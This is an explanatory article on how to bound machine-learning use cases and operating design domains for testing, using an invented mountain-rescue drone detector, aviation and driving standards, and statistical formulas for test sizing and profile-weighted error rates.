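# Bounding AI use cases for testing while keeping the benefit of generalisation

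## Why a testable use case and a generalising system pull apart

Test and evaluation establishes how well a system performs and under which conditions it fails. For most equipment, it produces a bounded statement, such as that an aircraft may fly between certain altitudes and speeds in certain weather. Test flights support these limits, and the regulator, commander or buyer who approves the aircraft relies on them. Machine learning complicates this process. Developers adjust a model against a large number of examples, correcting it when its output is wrong, instead of writing out a procedure. People want the model largely because it generalises, meaning that it also gives acceptable answers on cases that were not in its training. An approving authority therefore has to describe a use narrowly enough for tests to support it, but broadly enough for the system to be worth having.

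### A detector and some terms

As a hypothetical example, a mountain rescue service wants to use a small camera drone to find missing walkers. A neural network draws a box around anything in the drone's images that it classifies as a person, and a trained operator looks at each box and decides whether to send a team. The developer asks for approval to use the system on daylight images taken from 30 to 120 metres above the ground.

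The *use case* of this invented detector is the stated task, users and setting for which the authority approves it, here searches for missing walkers by trained crews over open country in one region. Its *operating envelope* is the conditions under which the developer claims that it performs as tested, here the limits on light and height plus whatever the developer adds about weather, terrain and season. Engineers in driving and aviation write the envelope down formally and call the result an *operational design domain* (ODD). Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* that a convincing safety claim needs an argument, with evidence, that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context, and that the ODD usually defines that context. A structured argument of this kind is called an *assurance case*.

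The *test article* is the exact combination of software version, camera, detection threshold and operator that went through the tests. The operator is part of it because an operator who ignores half the boxes changes the result. *Coverage* is the share of the envelope's conditions, or combinations of them, that the tests included. The *operating profile* is how often each condition occurs in real use.

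A good score inside an envelope can still be a poor guide. An authority needs *explainable test performance*, meaning a result whose conditions the tester knows well enough to say what it covers, why it should hold there and where it stops holding. The term does not refer to explaining single outputs, such as why the network boxed a particular boulder. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit research body, gives a hypothetical case in which the tester does not know why the result holds. In many parts of the world the ground rises at the edge of the road, at a kerb or a bank. A car that learns to drive there may respond to the rise and appear to detect road edges well. At a cliff there is no rise, so the car drives over the edge. The score was accurate for the roads in the test, but nobody could say where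 it would stop holding because nobody knew what produced it.

### The argument in steps

The conflict between bounding a system and benefiting from its generalisation can be put as a short argument.

1. A test runs a finite number of cases, so it is a sample.
2. A sample supports a claim only about a stated population: the cases from which the tester drew it, and any others that a sound theory ties to them.
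3. Developers often choose learned systems for work whose conditions nobody can list in full.
4. Any population that a tester can state for such work will leave out some conditions in which the owner wants the system to perform.
5. So the tighter the claim, the better the tests support it and the less of the system's value it covers.

How much this proves depends on what counts as a sound theory. Porter and colleagues see two options for a tester: run every scenario, or run some and generalise to the rest. Most systems that work outdoors face too many scenarios to run them all. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates among the factors that vary, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. The invented detector is far simpler, but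 it still has 51,840 combinations from three height bands, four levels of light, six terrains, four seasons, five body postures, three degrees of contrast between clothing and ground, four degrees of vegetation cover and three camera angles.

Generalising from tests requires understanding what drives a system's behaviour. Aircraft testers understand aerodynamics, so they can fly near the edges of the flight envelope and infer safety in between. A pressure-triggered landmine is even easier, because anyone who knows the mechanism can predict without a trial that it will not distinguish valid targets from invalid ones. Porter and colleagues compare the mine with a sentinel robot that shoots any enemy who comes too close. The robot's task is much the same, but until testers know how it picks out a target, they can infer little about its performance in untested conditions.

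For learned systems, that account is mostly missing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) contrasts them with physical equipment, whose performance usually changes smoothly, with well-understood exceptions such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. With many machine-learning techniques, a small change in input can alter the output sharply. Unacceptable performance may then be scattered throughout the range of conditions rather than concentrated at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where it will occur. This is a reason not to extend a result beyond the tested conditions. Performance may also vary sharply inside the boundary, because drawing a boundary does not make performance more even, and the statistical limits of testing still apply there.

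The premise that conditions cannot all be listed has good support in defence. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written about the US Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook calls full prior knowledge of the scenarios "effectively impossible" when people write the requirements. Both judgements concern open and often hostile settings. The argument hardly applies to a camera above a conveyor belt with fixed lamps and a single product, because its owner can list nearly every condition it will meet.

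### Which kinds of generalisation conflict with a boundary

One meaning of generalisation is success on new cases from the same conditions. The invented detector finds a walker it has never seen, in a field it has never seen, at 80 metres on a clear July noon. Learning theory deals with exactly this. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, sets out a standard result. Suppose that training selects one rule from *C* candidates and that the rule makes no mistake on *m* training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further cases is at most

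(ln *C* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

With a million candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.17%. Neural networks allow far too many rules for such a simple count, and Condurache goes on to bounds that use subtler measures of complexity. These bounds still assume that training examples and later cases are drawn independently from one distribution. A tester specifies that distribution with an envelope and an operating profile. Bounding and generalisation work together here, because without a stated envelope nobody knows which cases the error rate refers to.

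Conditions can also change after testing, as when the first snow falls or a search runs into dusk. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the mix of cases in training or testing and the mix in use. It can happen within the envelope. If a crew tests mostly over pasture but then flies mostly over woodland, the detector's average score can fall even though its score in each tested condition stays the same. An *out-of-distribution input* is a case unlike anything in training or testing, such as a walker wrapped in a foil blanket. The detector may well work in snow, which would help the rescue service, but a summer test can't justify claiming that it does. If it does work, an envelope that excludes snow gives up that benefit.

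The conflict is sharper still for new tasks, which a strict use case rules out altogether. Someone at the rescue service might try the detector on livestock, or ask the operator to judge from its boxes whether a person is hurt. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook points out that people often use generative models, which produce text or images on request, for purposes quite different from those of their training, and that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs surprised its own developers. Testers may then have to find out which other tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how it does on the specified one. There are more such tasks to check for agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Repurposing is much older than machine learning. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recalls the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, which crews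 worked out how to use against moving vehicles. Where no operator is in continuous control to make such an adaptation, the Department expects that the burden of proving the reuse will probably fall on testers.

Adaptation after deployment is a different problem because it changes the system that was tested. If the invented detector retrains itself on its operator's corrections, the version the authority approved in spring no longer exists by autumn. The autonomy guidebook describes test results for such systems as only a snapshot, and gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, and it could be right for branches but wrong for other brown ground. Updates from the developer have a similar effect. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in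 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that updates may come within hours and days, where testers are used to months and years. Both kinds of change can make the evidence for an envelope out of date even if its wording stays the same.

### Could a programmer do a bounded task without learning?

An engineer might think the conflict is self-inflicted. If the authority can state the use case completely, a programmer can write code for it that testers can treat as ordinary software. Learning would then be needed only for open-ended tasks, which no test can support.

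This conflates two things that a specification can fix, the domain (which inputs will occur) and the function (which output belongs to each input). Let *X* be the set of images that satisfy the envelope, and let *f* be the rule that assigns "person" or "no person" to each part of an image in *X*. "Daylight, 30 to 120 metres" narrows *X* but does not constrain *f*. Within *X*, the same walker covers about sixteen times as many pixels at 30 metres as at 120, and may be standing, lying in bracken or half hidden by a tree, with a shadow longer than the body when the sun is low. People can label such images easily, but nobody knows how to write the rule they use in terms of pixel values, so developers use the labelled images in its place. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) counts this use of training data in place of a detailed specification among the specific challenges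 for safety assurance.

So people can specify a domain completely even when nobody can write the function, and a learned system keeps much of its value when its domain is strictly bounded. Condurache says machine learning is so widespread mainly because it handles unseen samples from the same distribution better than expert systems with hand-set parameters.

Attempts to write the function anyway tend to fail. In the autonomy guidebook, systems engineers try to specify that a robot arm shall avoid objects while it grasps a tool. Detailed requirements either contradict each other (touch no objects, grasp the tool) or rely on a list of objects to avoid that can never be complete. They also leave the designer nothing to do. If the engineers remove everything that looks untestable, the remaining requirements are too general to build from.

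The objection holds in some cases. Where the inputs are few and discrete, a lookup table can give the right answer for each, and a tester can check every row. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook treats the use of AI as a design choice rather than a system requirement, except for capabilities that only AI can deliver, such as rapid language translation. The invented drone should stop reporting detections above 120 metres, which only requires comparing an altimeter reading with that limit. Detection itself may also become simple enough for a hand-written rule if the envelope shrinks. For a night search over unbroken snow with a thermal camera, "a warm patch of at least so many pixels" might be enough, with the operator rejecting any deer. An authority that has tightened the envelope this far should ask for the hand-written rule, because its failures are much easier to predict.

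Even before that point, tuning a learned system hard to its envelope has a drawback. Porter and colleagues warn that over-optimising a system for one task can improve its performance on that task but make the system harder to upgrade or transfer to a related one. They therefore want testers to measure flexibility alongside performance.

### The conflict in practice

Testers already report much the same difficulty. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook lists unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity, very large numbers of parameters, a complex dependence on training data, and the rapid pace at which developers change the system. The Department concludes that together these undermine test teams' ability to generalise from particular tests to the evaluations that engineering and acquisition decisions depend on.

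The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, warns in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that the novel tactics systems learn in training may improve performance but hinder later adoption, unless developers weigh them early against the concerns of testers and operators. CNAS (2023) describes an air combat agent, built by the company Heron Systems, that took gunshots while the two aircraft flew at each other head-on. Nobody had programmed the agent to take that shot, which pilot training bans because of the risk of collision. Josh Wallin, who wrote the 2025 report, spoke at its launch about DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moving its dogfighting program from simulation to a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers were reasons for the test pilots to switch the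 autonomy off. Wallin gave no counts, and a pilot's refusal does not prove a manoeuvre unsafe. But a pilot in a real cockpit has a reason for caution that is absent in simulation, and a tactic that scored well there brings no benefit if the pilot will not allow it.

The episode fits a point Porter and colleagues made five years earlier. When a system performs unexpectedly well, testers lose as much confidence in the untested cases as when it performs unexpectedly badly, because either way they were wrong about how it decides. Commanders can plan around bad behaviour if it is predictable.

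In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) proposes replacing the question "Can an AI be trustworthy?" with whether a specific system, in a specific context, performs its task in line with legal obligations. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the narrower question is the one that a test can address. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), most assessments of algorithms audit a system's general properties without considering its operational envelope, although even vehicles have no standard assessment that covers a "generic" vehicle across all domains. The paper proposes extending the operational design domain (ODD) from driving to AI systems in general.

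## Writing down the operating envelope

"Daylight, 30 to 120 metres" is not precise enough to test the hypothetical detector against. It leaves open whether daylight includes the half hour after sunset, and whether the drone's height is measured from the take-off point or from the slope below it. To settle such questions, engineers usually first describe the intended operation, then list the conditions that could affect performance, set ranges and permitted combinations, assign data to them, and record what they have excluded.

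The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a detailed version of this procedure in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024). The paper anticipates future rules and is not yet binding.

### From the operation to a list of conditions

The first document is a *concept of operations*, which describes how people will use the system. EASA expects the applicant to list the end users, with their roles, expected training and goals, and to state how tasks are divided between person and machine. The applicant also writes scenarios, each a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event. Some scenarios must cover degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as it should. For the invented detector, one scenario might be a routine search of a hillside. Another might begin when cloud comes down mid-flight. The boxes become erratic, and the operator goes back to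 watching the plain video.

The applicant uses the scenarios to define the *operational domain*, the conditions under which the whole system should work. Aviation engineers have always recorded operating conditions, but EASA thinks they have not done so formally enough for learned systems. Developers of these systems need the description to decide which data to collect.

EASA sets these objectives without specifying a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It borrows heavily from driving, where the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) already sets a format. The method sorts conditions into three groups. *Scenery* is whatever stays in place, *environment* is mainly weather and atmosphere, and *dynamic elements* are the other participants and the system itself. Each row in the resulting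 table gives an attribute, a value or range, and a qualifier that includes or excludes it. A few rows for the invented detector might look like this.

| Group | Attribute | Qualifier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Terrain | Included | Pasture, moor, bog, scree, bare rock, open woodland |
| Scenery | Terrain | Excluded | Closed-canopy forest, built-up areas |
| Environment | Sun above horizon | Included | At least 5 degrees |
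| Environment | Falling rain or snow | Excluded | Any |
| Dynamic | Drone's height above the ground below it | Included | 30 to 120 metres |
| Dynamic | Movement of the person | Included | Still or walking |

Under the driving standard's convention, an attribute missing from the table counts as having no effect on the system, and the developers must check that this is true. The table above has no row for a misted lens or for snow lying on the ground, so a developer who uses it is claiming that neither matters. Werner and colleagues call an operational domain complete only if it omits no safety-relevant attribute, and they consider a single list for all of aviation infeasible. They draw attributes from the scenarios, compare them with existing standards, ask subject experts, and revise the concept of operations whenever they find a new condition. This will catch many omissions, but it stops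 when the experts can't think of anything else, which doesn't show that nothing is missing.

### Combinations and exclusions

A table in this format permits every combination of the values it lists. If the developer adds one row for dusk and another for rain, the table also permits rain at dusk, even if nobody has flown in those conditions. EASA's guidance deals with this by letting the permitted range of one parameter depend on the value of another. The detector's developer could allow 30 to 120 metres in full daylight but only 30 to 60 metres at dusk, when camera noise hides small figures.

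If a value is excluded, the crew must not use the system in that condition, or must switch it off if the condition arises. Exclusions can apply to how the system is used as well as to its surroundings. In a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants what the boundaries of the intended domain are and "What should the system not be used for?" One answer for the invented detector, which rows about weather or terrain would not cover, is that a crew should never take an absence of boxes as proof that a hillside is empty.

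### A separate envelope for the learned part

EASA next asks for a functional analysis, which breaks the system into functions and identifies those that rely on machine learning. The learned component gets its own envelope, and EASA uses the term ODD only for that envelope. In driving, an ODD covers the whole vehicle, so it corresponds to EASA's operational domain. Readers who move between the two fields can easily confuse the two kinds of ODD, so *component ODD* is a safer name for aviation's narrower version.

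The two levels exist because they serve different readers. A rescuer needs to know about light, height and terrain. The network receives only an array of pixel values produced by a lens, a sensor and a compression program, so its developers also need limits on blur, exposure and compression. According to EASA, a system-level description lacks the detail people need to select and prepare data. The applicant has to trace the component's parameters back to the system's wherever a counterpart exists, so that a change in one document shows up in the other.

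Werner and colleagues then bring data into the procedure by adding two columns to the component's table, one for the distribution of each parameter's values and one for the sensor that produces them. The distribution matters because a developer could take 95% of the detector's images at 40 metres and a handful at 110, and truthfully report data from the whole range. An error rate estimated from those images would be a poor guide to searches flown mostly at 110 metres. The sensor column helps developers trace errors in the data and see which conditions no sensor measures. Rain, for example, changes the images, but a drone without a rain gauge has no separate reading for it. Someone therefore has to record the weather while collecting images, even though that record is not an input to the network.

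Werner and colleagues applied their method to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of advice to pilots. They report that their component ODD is more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. The added detail helps testers, but it doesn't show that the ODD is complete, and the method still relies on developers' judgement to classify some attributes.

The guidance is still changing. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, if the developer freezes the model before approval. The invented detector qualifies unless it retrains itself in service. In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI, and operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still called the text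 a proposal in its September conference paper. In a separate notice, EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

### Sorting data by the boundary

Once a boundary exists, developers can classify each piece of data by where it lies relative to that boundary. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes categories for this, as groundwork for an industry standard. Its example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound).

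They imagine a learned component that works during take-off. Its ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model inside the component to sea level and above. The software around the model has to handle the lower take-offs without passing them to the model. The categories below are relative to the model's own ODD.

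| Category | Meaning | Example from the take-off envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary data inside the boundary | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner that the aircraft will not meet | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists |
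| Outlier | Data outside the boundary | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | Data inside only because of a processing error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, which a scaling error turns into 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Data inside only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

A point can belong to one category for the model and another for the component that contains it. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but ordinary for the component. Outliers can also show that the boundary is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If they appear in service, either someone is using the component on aircraft it was never meant for, or the developers missed a requirement and should have set the limit at, say, 0.5.

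Novelty data cause the most difficulty. The written envelope in the example has two parameters and omits air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model may treat a take-off that belongs at Mach 0.3 as an ordinary one at 0.225. (These numbers are illustrative, since a gap that wide would need air far hotter than any airport's.) The model then gives a wrong response even though every listed parameter is within its limits. A bright morning after a snowfall would cause the same problem for the invented detector. The sun is up, nothing is falling and the drone is at 80 metres, so the conditions satisfy every row of the table.

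Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to catch novelty data during use. If the developers had known which feature to watch, they would have put it in the ODD, and the data would no longer be novel. A check on the output can catch such data when the response falls outside a plausible range. Otherwise they are found in testing, in a review of the ODD or in service records. The early search for parameters therefore matters more than it seems to, because later safeguards mostly rely on the same list. Inliers are hard to spot because, after the scaling error, nothing distinguishes them from good data. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs. On the drone, a laser rangefinder could be used to check the altimeter.

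### When people and networks divide conditions differently

Adding a row for lying snow would repair that omission. But people choose categories that make sense to them, while a network responds to numerical patterns in its input, and adding rows does less to fix that mismatch. Under the same midday sun, a walker in a pale jacket stands out against dark heather but is almost invisible against limestone. Both images count as "clear daylight" in the envelope, though the network may process them very differently. Conversely, a camera that lengthens its exposure at dusk can produce an image with pixel values similar to those of a dull noon, so the envelope may separate two images that the network handles alike.

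In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid argue that it is dangerous to rely heavily on a human-written domain, because a neural network does not understand its surroundings as people do. Simple sensors can check whether a physical component is within its working range, and a human operator understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers, but neither holds for a neural network. As an example, they show a photograph of street art on a building, which a widely used object detector labelled as a bus. They write that more detailed domain descriptions and more training data would "plug a few more holes", but would leave the mismatch in place and may create false confidence. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain will trouble a network as much as it troubles people.

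They propose starting with the human description, building the model, and then examining it to find out where it actually works. Safety engineers would compare the two to find gaps and decide how to handle each. Retraining would be worthwhile only if a gap poses a severe risk and no other measure covers it better, because each new version may have a different actual domain and so disrupt the existing safety analysis.

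The paper reports no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure whether the approach is feasible. Translating a network's internal representation into conditions that a safety engineer can use is an open problem. Their other example is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path. This is weaker support than it appears, since a more careful human list of road users might have included people pushing bicycles. The general point does not depend on that case, though, because nothing in a network's training makes it group images the way an envelope's author does.

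A partial remedy is to describe some conditions by what reaches the sensor. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur alongside weather among the parameters for optical systems. The detector's developer could keep "daylight" for the crew's briefing and add to the component ODD a minimum contrast between a person-sized patch and its background. This measure is closer to what the network receives and would distinguish heather from limestone backgrounds. It is still a person's guess about what affects the network's performance, which a tester can check by seeing whether errors cluster at low contrast.

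### Deriving the boundary from records

Inferring the boundary from data also reduces dependence on a human list. Experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but they struggle to say in advance how parameters constrain one another, especially when weather is involved. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate per parameter, and builds the envelope around the points.

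The obvious method is to draw the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the recorded points. But the hull also includes any region in the middle where nobody recorded anything. Christensen and colleagues offer an alternative that follows the points more closely.

1. Separate the records that belong in the envelope from any known to lie outside it, and set some of the first kind aside for step 6.
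2. Merge duplicates, so that a condition does not gain weight merely because someone recorded it often.
3. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining record **x**ᵢ:

   αᵢ(**x**) = exp(−½ (**x** − **x**ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (**x** − **x**ᵢ))

   Its value is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets the width according to the spacing of neighbouring records, and isolated records get narrower functions.
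4. Combine them into one score for any condition **x**:

   α(**x**) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(**x**))

If two records contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
5. Compute the score at every record known to lie outside. Where it is too high, narrow the function that contributes most, and repeat until all these scores are low enough.
6. Use the records set aside to choose the threshold above which a condition counts as inside. With 99 of these records and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new condition from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly classed as outside.

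Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose envelope was known from earlier research. They used 622,110 records for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal, with a million test points for each. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points that the method admitted lay inside the known envelope. But at the threshold for a 10% tolerance, it admitted only 59% of the test points inside the vertical envelope and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

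These figures are compatible with the 10% tolerance because the tolerance weights conditions by how often they occur in the records, whereas half of the test points were spread evenly over the whole envelope and a little beyond it, including large parts that no recorded flight had reached. An envelope drawn from data can therefore cover most of the use seen so far and still omit much of what the system could do.

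The new method clearly outperformed the convex hull. In one test, Christensen and colleagues cut out the region where two aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of their closest approach. The hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of held-out points from that region, while the new method admitted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given records marking the region as outside. However, the threshold needs to be chosen with care, because a fixed value of 0.5 admitted 86% of the points that should have been excluded from an artificial envelope with five parameters.

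The method's largest limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that it finds where data are dense, and dense data need not be safe data. If crews had often flown the invented detector in fog and recorded the flights as normal, fog would be inside the envelope however badly the detector performed. A harmless condition that nobody recorded would be outside it. The test points also came from the same processes as the records, so the results don't cover conditions that change between development and use. The method also doesn't find the model's actual domain, as Ryan and McDermid want, because it doesn't check whether the model's outputs are right.

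It would also be harder to apply to a camera. The collision-avoidance records consist of a few physical quantities, such as vertical separation and time to closest approach, so the distance between two records is meaningful. An image has millions of pixel values, and there is no natural distance between an image of bog and one of scree. A developer could first use another network to compress each image into a few numbers, but Christensen and colleagues deliberately avoid learned detectors of unfamiliar data because such a detector would need its own assurance and its own ODD. For the drone, their method is most useful as a check on the written table. Height, sun angle and measured contrast from past flights would show which permitted combinations nobody has flown and which flights fell outside the table.

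### How wide to draw the detector's envelope

To decide how much the envelope should include, the authority needs the operating profile in addition to these methods. Suppose the invented rescue service plans 1,000 flight hours a year, with 620 in clear daylight, 230 at dusk or night in clear weather, and 150 in rain or snow. An envelope limited to clear daylight would exclude 380 of those hours, or 38%.

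A narrower operating envelope leaves fewer combinations of conditions to test. The detector has 51,840, which cover four levels of light (high sun, low sun, dusk and night) but not weather. Limiting the light to high and low sun halves the number to 25,920. Adding weather with three values (dry, rain and snow) triples the number of combinations. To compare the options between these extremes, the service also has to split its wet hours by time of day. Suppose 110 are in daylight and 40 are at dusk or night.

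| Envelope for the invented detector | Hours covered | Hours given up | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 620 | 38% | 25,920 |
| Daylight in any weather | 730 | 27% | 77,760 |
| Clear weather at any hour | 850 | 15% | 51,840 |
| Any weather at any hour | 1,000 | 0% | 155,520 |

The narrowest envelope keeps 62% of the hours with a sixth of the combinations. If the service wants to cover more hours, adding clear nights is better on these numbers than adding wet days, because it brings in twice as many hours with fewer new combinations. Adding the last 150 hours triples the number of combinations.

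The count is only a rough guide to testing effort. Some combinations hardly ever occur, such as falling snow in summer, and the number of test cases each combination needs has to be worked out statistically. Night flying might also require a thermal camera, which would make the system a different test article with its own data.

Hours are also an imperfect measure of benefit. Families tend to report a walker missing when he fails to come home in the evening, so the 230 hours at dusk and night may include the searches in which the detector would help most. But the crew can still fly during those hours and watch the video without boxes, so the service loses only what the detector would have added to the search.

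The choice of envelope can also change the profile it was based on. If the authority approves only clear daylight, some crews may wait until morning to launch, and next year's log will then contain fewer night flights than the service needed. If the authority later used that log to decide whether night approval was worthwhile, it would underestimate the demand. The service should therefore also record the searches that it postponed or flew without the detector because of the envelope.

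## Testing inside the envelope and stating what the result covers

An operating envelope doesn't specify how many cases a tester should take from each of its conditions. That choice can change a system's score by several percentage points even if the system stays the same. A tester therefore also needs the operating profile, and enough cases to rule out chance.

### Why a score needs an operating profile

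Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a company that sells a classifier for telling dogs from cats and promises a German customer 90% accuracy. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each collect 1,000 pictures. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. One would accept the classifier and the other would reject it, although both labelled every picture correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have got this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by each animal's share in Germany.

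The same calculation works for any envelope that a tester can divide into conditions. If condition *i* makes up a share φᵢ of real use and the system's error rate there is *e*ᵢ, the overall error rate is

*E* = φ₁*e*₁ + φ₂*e*₂ + … + φₖ*e*ₖ

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines the same quantity for single inputs, as the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong when inputs occur at the frequencies given in the operating profile.

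For the hypothetical detector, an error means failing to draw a box around a walker who is in view. The weights come from the rescue service's planned flight hours.

| Condition (invented figures) | Share of hours | Error rate | Contribution to *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 62% | 1% | 0.62 points |
| Dusk or night, clear weather | 23% | 6% | 1.38 points |
| Rain or snow | 15% | 20% | 3.00 points |
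| All hours | 100% | | 5.0% |

The detector's error is 5.0% over all flying hours. Rain and snow make up only 15% of those hours but account for three of the five percentage points. Limiting the envelope to clear daylight keeps 62% of the hours and lowers the error within them to 1%. The detector itself has not changed, so a developer who advertises the 1% has to state the envelope alongside it.

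The weights should also be in the same unit as the errors. Here the errors are per walker but the weights are in hours, and more walkers may be in view per hour at some times than at others. If 40% of walkers appear in clear daylight, 40% at dusk or night and 20% in rain or snow, the detector misses 6.8% of them. Publishing the error for each condition as well as the total lets anyone recalculate the total for a different profile. In a wet year with 550, 200 and 250 hours in the three conditions, the hourly figure would rise from 5.0% to 6.75%.

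A system can meet a requirement on average while failing it for one group of cases. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that may miss at most one person in 100 million on the track. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people. With equal numbers of each, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system passes, although its error rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. He concludes that the tester must show the required quality separately for each group, using cases from that group's part of the profile. The rescue service might reach the same conclusion about rain, since a 5% average is of little use to a crew searching in a downpour.

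### Turning the envelope into a probability model

A profile with three conditions is easy to write down, but one with dozens of attributes is harder because the attributes depend on each other and a full table of their joint probabilities soon becomes too large to maintain. Wiesbrock's solution is a *probabilistically extended ontology*, a structured list of the things and properties in an envelope, with a probability for each combination. He develops it for self-driving trains, but the steps would be much the same for the invented detector.

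1. List the relevant things and their attributes, and divide each attribute into classes, such as the detector's four levels of light.
2. Treat each combination of classes as an abstract test case, such as a person lying on scree under a low sun.
3. Find out how often each class occurs overall, ignoring the other attributes. Weather services and flight logs can supply many of these figures. Sometimes a known formula will do, as with German wind speeds, which follow a standard statistical curve.
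4. State how attributes depend on each other. Snow does not fall in hot weather, for example, and temperature tends to peak around midday. An algorithm then finds joint probabilities that keep the overall frequencies from step 3 and follow the stated dependencies as closely as those frequencies allow. The modeller can loosen a dependency by adding noise.
5. Draw abstract cases at random with these probabilities, and make each one concrete by picking values within its classes. A speed class of 50 to 150 km/h might yield 87 km/h. The tester then stages or simulates the scene.
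6. Run the cases until there are enough for the required confidence.

Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the classes until every case in a combination has about the same probability of failure. "Daylight over rock" would break this rule for the invented detector, since only pale jackets blend into limestone. He admits that testers can hardly achieve this systematically, and advises them to make the model as fine as they can. Fine divisions quickly become unmanageable. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) uses cells small enough for each to have a single correct label, and needs 62,500 of them for a toy problem with two input numbers.

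For step 6, Wiesbrock gives two formulas for the number of random tests *n*. The first is for estimating the failure rate to within a margin *d*:

*n* ≥ (*z* / *d*)² *p̂*

Here *p̂* is the failure rate in the tests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a failure rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the tester needs 1,921 tests. The system passes if *p̂* is below the permitted rate by more than the margin, so a measured 5% would satisfy a limit of 6.5% but not one of 5.5%.

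The second formula is for a system whose true failure rate *p* the developer expects to be about half the permitted rate *p*₀:

*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

α is the risk of rejecting a system that is as good as the developer expects, and β is the risk of accepting one whose failure rate is *p*₀. An approving authority will care most about β. For a limit *p*₀ of 1%, an expected failure rate of 0.5%, α of 20% and β of 5%, the formula gives about 1,990 tests, and the authority can accept the system with up to 12 failures.

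A more precise claim takes more tests to check. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, consider a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. They find that checking this claim takes at least 9,326 tests, with at most 513 failures, even if the tester tolerates a 20% risk of accepting a false claim and a 20% risk of rejecting a true one.

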